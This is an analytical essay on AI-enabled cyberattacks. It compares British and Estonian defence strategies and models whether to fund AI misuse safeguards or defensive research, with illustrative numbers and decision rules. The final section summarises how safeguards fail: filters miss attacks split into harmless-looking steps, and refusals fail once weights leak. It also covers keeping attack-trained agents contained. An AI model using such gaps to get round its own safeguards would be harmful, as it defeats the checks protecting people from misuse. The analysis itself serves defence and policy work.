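The white paper argues that AI has reduced the work needed to attempt an attack from months of expert labour to hours of computing. Attackers can run many attempts at once and carry on even if most of them fail. Defenders have to cover every route, and responding to a false alarm can cut off a hospital or freeze payments. They also have less time to act, because the average delay between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

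Suppose an attacker has £1m, enough for 100 attempts at £10,000 each. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to £100, the same money pays for 10,000. For a defender who spends £500 investigating each attempt, the bill would rise from £50,000 to £5m without any increase in the attacker's budget.

This is a strong argument against defences that deal with attacks one at a time, but a weaker one against defences whose cost doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Security keys bought for £2m, for example, would stop the ten-thousandth attack with a stolen password as well as the first. Automated defence could also make each investigation cheaper, which is part of the case for Cyber Shield. Raieste and colleagues accept much of this. They too recommend automated defence, along with minimum security standards and limits on how many systems each regulated organisation may expose to the internet.

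The two countries' approaches overlap but have different priorities. Britain's new programmes mainly aim to find weaknesses and stop attacks, while the Estonian paper starts with the question of which services must survive a successful attack.

### When searching beats a short list

Suppose a government has £100m. It could fund a national search that would find 10,000 serious flaws, and each repair would prevent £30,000 of expected loss. Or it could build fallbacks for ten essential services, each of which has a 5% yearly chance of a five-day outage costing £100m a day. A working fallback would shorten an outage to one day.

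| Use of £100m | Loss prevented in a year |
|---|---|
| Search, with 20% of flaws repaired | £60m |
| Search, with 60% repaired | £180m |
| Fallbacks that work half the time | £100m |
| Fallbacks that always work | £200m |

The search pays for itself only if organisations repair at least a third of the flaws, and it beats reliable fallbacks only if they repair more than two-thirds. If they repair 20%, the government could do better by moving £20m from the search to helping with repairs. The search would then find 8,000 flaws, but the move would pay off if the repair rate rose above 25%.

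These figures are invented, but they show why readiness matters so much to the British plan. The £24m for public services is about a third of NERV's budget. The comparison is rough, because Cyber Shield should also carry out some repairs and the £90m promised in April may help smaller firms carry out their own.

### What each approach leaves exposed

A search leaves a country exposed wherever an organisation can't or won't act on the findings. It also misses flaws the tools don't recognise, and reveals little about how a hospital would operate if its network failed. A central record of weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. Raieste and colleagues propose protecting their live map of the state's digital systems as a top-tier service, and NERV's findings would need similar protection.

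Prioritising a short list of essential services leaves small firms and councils with weaker protection, and attackers may shift to them. The loss of one small firm may be tolerable, but a simultaneous attack on thousands could do more harm than an outage at a listed service. Attackers can also use weakly protected suppliers to reach essential services. Fallbacks are better at keeping services running than at keeping data secret. A second copy of the population register keeps identity checks running after an attack, but it can't undo the theft of everyone's personal details.

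The list protects nothing until someone builds the fallbacks. *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Estonia is copying its state systems to the cloud so that it could govern from abroad after an invasion. But the auditor general told parliament in November that by June only 13 of 122 critical information systems could operate from outside the country, according to *Estonia’s Digital Safety Net Slips* (Teige, 2026). The shortfall shows that even a country with long experience of cyberattacks can find it hard to turn a list into working backups, though it isn't a test of the white paper, which came out only in June.

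### Measuring which approach works

Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, notes that "highly significant" incidents in Britain rose by 50% in a year. The rise could mean that defences are failing, or that attackers are trying harder even as defences improve, so counting serious attacks won't show whether the defences are working.

For Britain, the most useful early figure would be the share of NERV's findings that organisations fix within, say, 30 days. The government could also measure the effect on losses with a randomised trial like the one suggested for hospitals. NERV probably can't scan everyone at once, so the government could choose at random which organisations to scan first.

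Estonia could publish how many top-tier functions have switched to their fallback in a rehearsal, how long the switch took and how much normal traffic the fallback carried. Rehearsals matter because real failures are rare. In the example with ten services, there is a 60% chance that none fails in a given year even without fallbacks, so a year without failures would be little evidence that the spending had helped.

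To compare the two approaches, both governments would need to record the hours of essential service people lost, the cost of attacks on everyone else, and the amount each government actually spent. Britain might do better on losses across the economy and Estonia on hours of lost service. The choice would then depend on how much a country is willing to pay to avoid a national outage.

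## Model safeguards or defensive research: comparing them in one calculation

Britain and Estonia were choosing among ways to protect targets. A government or foundation can also pay for better misuse safeguards on AI models. A safeguard works at once, but only until open-weight models become as capable as the model it protects. Defensive research takes longer and may fail, but a tool that works protects people whichever model the attacker uses.

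The calculation below compares one model safeguards project with one defensive research project. Its inputs are illustrative, and changing them one at a time shows which ones a funder most needs to estimate accurately.

### A break-even lead time of about four months

Suppose AI-enabled attacks cause harm, H, of $1bn a year, and a funder looks five years ahead. It can afford one of two projects that cost the same:

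- A safeguard stops half the harm from the closed models it covers, which account for 60% of all the harm. After T years, open-weight models catch up, attackers switch to them, and the safeguard saves nothing more.
- A research project has a 30% chance of producing a tool that cuts all the harm by 10%, starting 18 months from now.

The expected savings are

safeguard = 0.6 × 0.5 × H × T

research = 0.3 × 0.1 × H × (5 − 1.5)

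With a lead time of six months, the safeguard saves $150m. The research saves $350m if it works and nothing if it fails, an average of $105m. The average savings are equal when the lead time (T) is 0.35 years, or about 4.2 months.

This break-even point falls within AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking skills. At four months the safeguard saves $100m and the research is slightly better, but at seven months the safeguard saves $175m and is clearly better. Attackers may also switch to open-weight models before those models fully catch up, because they are cheaper to run. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models always solved.

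The $1bn is close to the $893m in losses that KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports for AI-related scams in 2025, based on 22,364 complaints from victims. The true figure could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, because the FBI could confirm the use of AI in only $632m of the $8.6bn lost to investment scams. However, the total doesn't measure uplift, because some of these scams would have succeeded without AI.

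An error in H, the yearly harm, doesn't change which project is better, because H multiplies both savings, but it can change whether either is worth buying. If each project costs $80m, both are worth buying when H is $1bn, because they save $150m and $105m. If H is $500m, they save $75m and $52.5m, which is less than either project costs.

### Which inputs change the ranking

Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the others alone.

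| Input | Starting value | Research is better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 6 months | Below 4.2 months |
| Share of harm from the covered models | 60% | Below 42% |
| Share of that harm the safeguard stops | 50% | Below 35% |
| Chance that the research works | 30% | Above 43% |
| Cut in harm if it works | 10% | Above 14.3% |
| Delay before the tool helps | 18 months | Never |
| Period counted | 5 years | Above 6.5 years |
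| Yearly growth in harm | 0% | Above about 12% |
| Yearly harm at the start | $1bn | Never |

Speeding up the research wouldn't be enough to rank it above the safeguard, because even a tool that was ready immediately would only match the safeguard's expected saving of $150m.

The 60% share of harm attributed to closed models may be too high. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. If closed models account for less than 42% of the harm, defensive research is a better choice than model safeguards.

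Growth in harm favours research because most of the benefits of research come later. According to PPC Land, losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025. If AI-enabled harm grew that fast for five years, the research would save about $229m and the safeguard about $159m. But the 26% covers a single year and mostly crimes with no known link to AI.

AI's hacking ability is growing much faster than that. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The length of tasks AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Losses may not grow as fast, because attackers have to adopt the new tools and find victims. Saxe points out that AI has been able to help with scams and impersonation for years, but this hasn't transformed how attackers work.

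The least reliable inputs are the research project's chance of success and its effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. The effect depends partly on adoption, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that firms may lack the money and staff to put a defence in place even where defenders have the advantage in theory. If a tool removes 20% of the harm to those who install it, and half of the potential victims install it, total harm falls by 10%. If only a quarter install it, total harm falls by 5% and the research saves an expected $52.5m. The saving also shrinks if attackers find a way around the tool. A tool that stops working after two years saves an expected $60m.

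Changing one input at a time can make a ranking look more robust than it is. If either the lead time falls to five months or the covered share of harm falls to 50%, the safeguard saves $125m and still ranks ahead of the research. If both fall, it saves only $104m and the research is slightly better.

The calculation covers only one generation of AI. Developers can reuse a safeguard on the next closed model, but it then prevents only some of the harm that attackers couldn't cause with open-weight models.

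### What a pilot study is worth

A funder who isn't sure whether the research will work can pay for a small test first. The most that such a test could be worth is the value of perfect information. With perfect information, the funder would choose the research in the 30% of cases where it works and the safeguard in the other 70%:

0.3 × $350m + 0.7 × $150m = $210m

Without any information, the best choice is the safeguard, which saves $150m. A pilot is therefore worth at most $60m.

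Real pilots make mistakes. If a pilot is right 80% of the time, both when the research would work and when it wouldn't, the expected saving is $177m and the pilot is worth $27m. A pilot that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder would buy the safeguard whatever the result. Even an encouraging result would raise the chance that the research will work to only 39%, below the 43% at which research becomes the better choice.

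Waiting for the result also has a cost. Suppose a perfect pilot takes three months and both projects have to wait for it. The safeguard then has only three months of lead time left and saves $75m, while the research saves $325m if it works. The average is

0.3 × $325m + 0.7 × $75m = $150m

This is exactly what the funder could have saved by buying the safeguard immediately, so the pilot is worth nothing. A funder should look for a test that takes only weeks, or one that can run while the safeguard is working.

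A funder can use the same method to decide which uncertainty to study. Suppose the lead time is equally likely to be three months or nine. A funder who knew it was three months would choose the research and save $105m, while one who knew it was nine would choose the safeguard and save $225m. The average is $165m, compared with $150m for the best choice without a forecast, so a perfect forecast of the lead time is worth at most $15m. In this example, the funder should be willing to pay up to four times as much to learn whether the research will work.

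### Using the lead time to prepare

A funder that can afford both projects saves $255m. The savings don't overlap, because the safeguard works for the first six months and the tool arrives after 18 months, which leaves a year with no protection from either.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the time defenders have to prepare for a new AI ability. The buffer starts when people can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that ability becomes widely available. Toner argues for using this time to strengthen society's defences instead of trying to keep dangerous models from attackers indefinitely.

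Her argument depends on the difference between the most advanced AI at any moment and AI with a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can watch the few companies that can afford it. But once a model can help a novice attack a power grid, the cost of building another model that can do the same falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models that run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI from a year earlier or less. A ban on models with a fixed level of ability would have to cover more people as the cost fell.

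Toner contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are easier to control because they require enriched uranium. Even so, controlling them has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military action, as a blog post from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out.

There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of an ability, such as by keeping the newest models closed for a time. In the example, each extra month of lead time lets the safeguard save another $25m. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier. If a forecast lets the research start a year sooner, the tool is ready just as open-weight models catch up, which raises research's expected saving to $135m and the total to $285m.

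The projects can also make each other more valuable. Suppose the lead time from the safeguard lets researchers test their tool against the newest closed model before attackers have anything similar, which raises the chance of success from 30% to 40%. The research then saves another $35m on average, and part of that gain is due to the safeguard.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides preparation into three kinds: avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and limiting the damage afterwards. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secret designs.

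| Kind of measure | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Defence | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, let only a few people open the designs |
| Remedy | Store false designs among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful |

Few of these measures require new technology, so a funder comparing a safeguard with research should also consider paying organisations to use existing defences. This may take effect in much less than 18 months.

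Bernardi and colleagues regard adaptation as a complement to safeguards. They compare the combination to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that still happens. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. This shows that governments can fund both at once, though the share isn't a target for AI spending.

The break-even model leaves out another benefit of adaptation. A better-protected society can allow more use of the same AI, whereas safeguards block some useful work along with the harmful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that releasing an open-weight model determines how much danger society is exposed to, while society's resilience determines how much of that danger is acceptable. It adds that open models can improve resilience by giving defenders tools they control.

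The lead time helps only if defenders act during it. Repair still lags behind discovery, as Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, also finds. Toner admits that the lead time may be too short, or the changes too hard, especially if several dangerous abilities arrive together. In biology, defence may take longer than attack. *Small models, big threats* suggests that it could be much easier to design a biological weapon with AI than to produce a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population.

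### When a disaster has to get past several defences

Some disasters happen only if several defences fail in turn. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

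p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that prevention fails, g is the probability that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the probability that resilience fails once both have failed.

The formula applies to smaller disasters too. Suppose there is a 10% chance in the next decade that attackers get into a country's power grid. If they do, there is a 50% chance that they cause a national blackout, and then a 20% chance that engineers can't restore power within a week. The probability of a blackout lasting more than a week is therefore 1%. Halving any of the three numbers halves that probability to 0.5%.

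Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing proportional cuts, because a cut of one percentage point can reduce the total risk by very different amounts. Lowering the 10% by one point cuts the total risk by a tenth, while lowering the 50% by one point cuts it by only a fiftieth. A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so it makes more sense to pay for deflecting asteroids and storing food than for trying to stop an impact from becoming a catastrophe.

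Whether to strengthen all three defences depends on the budget. Suppose halving the chance of failure costs $10m for prevention, $15m for response and $20m for recovery, and each further halving for the same defence costs three times as much as the last. With $10m, a government should spend everything on prevention. With $45m, it can halve all three chances of failure and cut the risk of a long blackout to an eighth. Spending only on prevention would pay for two halvings and cut the risk to a quarter.

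The funder can quickly compare other measures with the safeguard and the research in the same way. Over five years, AI-enabled attacks in the example cause $5bn of harm, of which the safeguard prevents 3% and the research an expected 2.1%. If backups cost the same and would cut the average damage per attack by 5% from the start, the funder should buy the backups instead.

The formula doesn't include the effect of one defence on another, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that blocks hacking requests might halve the chance that attackers get into the grid, but it might also stop engineers from using AI to contain an attack. If the chance of a break-in causing a national blackout then rose from 50% to 75%, the total risk would fall by a quarter instead of half.

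One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision at an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack elsewhere. Cybersecurity teams can be overloaded too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical software flaws in October 2026 and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. A major attack that month might have met a slower response than usual, which is a reason to pay for some spare capacity.

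### Choosing when the probabilities are guesses

The safeguard saves more on average if the research has a 30% chance of working. But if experts' estimates of that chance vary from 20% to 60%, the expected saving from research could range from $70m to $210m, and comparing averages is no longer enough to choose between the two.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) begins with a rule that decision theorists agree on, which is to reject any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. That doesn't help here, because each project is better in one case. The paper then sets out three well-known ways to choose between options. Maximising expected welfare means choosing the option with the best average result. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret,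 where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best possible result in the same circumstances.

| | If the research works | If the research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the safeguard | $150m | $150m |
| Saving from the research | $350m | $0 |
| Regret after choosing the safeguard | $200m | $0 |
| Regret after choosing the research | $0 | $150m |

The rules don't all lead to the same choice:

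| Rule | Safeguard | Research | Choice | Lead time above which the safeguard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected saving | $150m | $105m | Safeguard | 4.2 months |
| Highest worst-case saving | $150m | $0 | Safeguard | Any |
| Smallest maximum regret | $200m | $150m | Research | 7 months |

Maximin favours the safeguard even if the lead time is a single day, because the research might save nothing. A funder who always followed maximin would never pay for research that might fail, however much it could save. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

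Minimax regret has the opposite weakness in this case. It doesn't use probabilities, so it would favour the research even if the chance of success were 1%. It also depends on which possibilities the funder includes. If the funder includes a lead time of 12 months, the largest regret from choosing the research rises to $300m and the rule favours the safeguard, however unlikely that lead time is. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that such rules deal with "known unknowns", so they offer no protection against a possibility that nobody has listed.

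Climate researchers use minimax regret when they can't agree how likely different models are to be right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy under each model, calculates how far each candidate policy falls short of it, and chooses the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. It also tries choosing the policy with the smallest average shortfall. In the example here, that rule would favour the research, whose unweighted average shortfall is $75m, against $100m for the safeguard. But an unweighted average is equivalent to assuming that the research has a 50% chance of working, and a funder should state that assumption.

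If the funder can divide the money, spending 57% on the research and 43% on the safeguard lowers the maximum regret to about $86m. This assumes that each project's saving is proportional to the money spent on it. A partly funded classifier may be useless, so dividing the money makes more sense for a funder choosing among many small projects.

A sensible way to combine these rules is to start with expected savings and check whether every plausible estimate leads to the same choice. If nobody thinks the research has more than a 40% chance of success, the funder can choose the safeguard without settling on an exact figure. Minimax regret is more useful when the plausible estimates lie on both sides of 43% and the funder can't quickly learn more.

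Extreme losses may require a limit on the worst outcomes. Suppose that, in addition to the $1bn of ordinary harm, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $50bn. This adds $500m to the expected yearly loss. If each project reduces this risk by the same proportion as it reduces ordinary harm, both projects' expected savings rise by half and the safeguard remains the better buy.

Suppose the government decides that the chance of such an attack over five years must not exceed 2%. The chance is 4.9% with no new spending, 4.8% with the safeguard and 4.6% with research that works. Neither project comes close to meeting the limit, so the government needs another measure, such as tested backups that would turn a $50bn disaster into a much smaller one. Comparing only the two expected savings would not have shown that both projects miss the limit.

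### Should defenders train AI to attack?

Some researchers think that safeguards can't be enough and that the best defensive research requires AI that is good at hacking. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that sophisticated attacks used to take so much skilled labour that criminals saved them for valuable targets and used crude tools against everyone else. They argue that AI agents can adapt an attack to each of thousands of victims at little extra cost.

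They find a weakness in each common safeguard. Removing hacking material from training data doesn't stop a model from working out an attack by reasoning about how software behaves. Filters that examine single requests can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. Refusal training and access controls fail once attackers have the weights. But a safeguard with gaps can still be worth its cost, and the one in the break-even model misses half the harm from the AI models it covers.

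Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders train AI agents to hack on cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks. Hacking suits this kind of training because success is easy to recognise. The agents would show how attackers might break in, and defenders would use the results to make repairs, write tests and train other agents that only detect and fix flaws. Developers would release the defensive agents and keep the attacking ones on the range. They would record everything the attacking agents did and place tighter controls on more capable versions.

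The paper, published in February, described trained agents that can find unknown flaws as still largely unexplored. By April, Anthropic had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview. The more urgent questions now are who should have these models and whether anyone can contain them.

The main objection is that an attacking agent could spread if someone stole its weights or misused authorised access. Zhuo and colleagues concede that limiting the agents to responsible researchers would be a significant challenge, and they recommend technical access controls because a model's own refusals may not be enough. Papadatos, of SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Even the defensive results carry some risk, because security fixes can be used to build exploits, as happened with Firefox.

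Saxe would go further than Zhuo and colleagues by making the strongest hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before release. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI may help defenders more. This argument is reasonable for expert attackers, but it barely covers amateurs, who gained most from AI in SaferAI's models.

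In the break-even model, the disagreement depends on whether an attack-trained agent's benefit to research exceeds the expected cost of a leak. Suppose the agent would double the research project's chance of success to 60%, adding $105m to the expected saving. If it leaks after a year and raises harm by 10% for the remaining four years, the leak costs $400m. Training the agent is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below about 26%.

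If an open-weight model with the same skills would appear six months after the leak, the leak adds only $50m of harm, and the agent would be worth training even if a leak were certain. A short lead time therefore weakens both the case for safeguards and the main objection to attack-trained defenders. That objection is strongest for abilities that attackers would otherwise take years to get.
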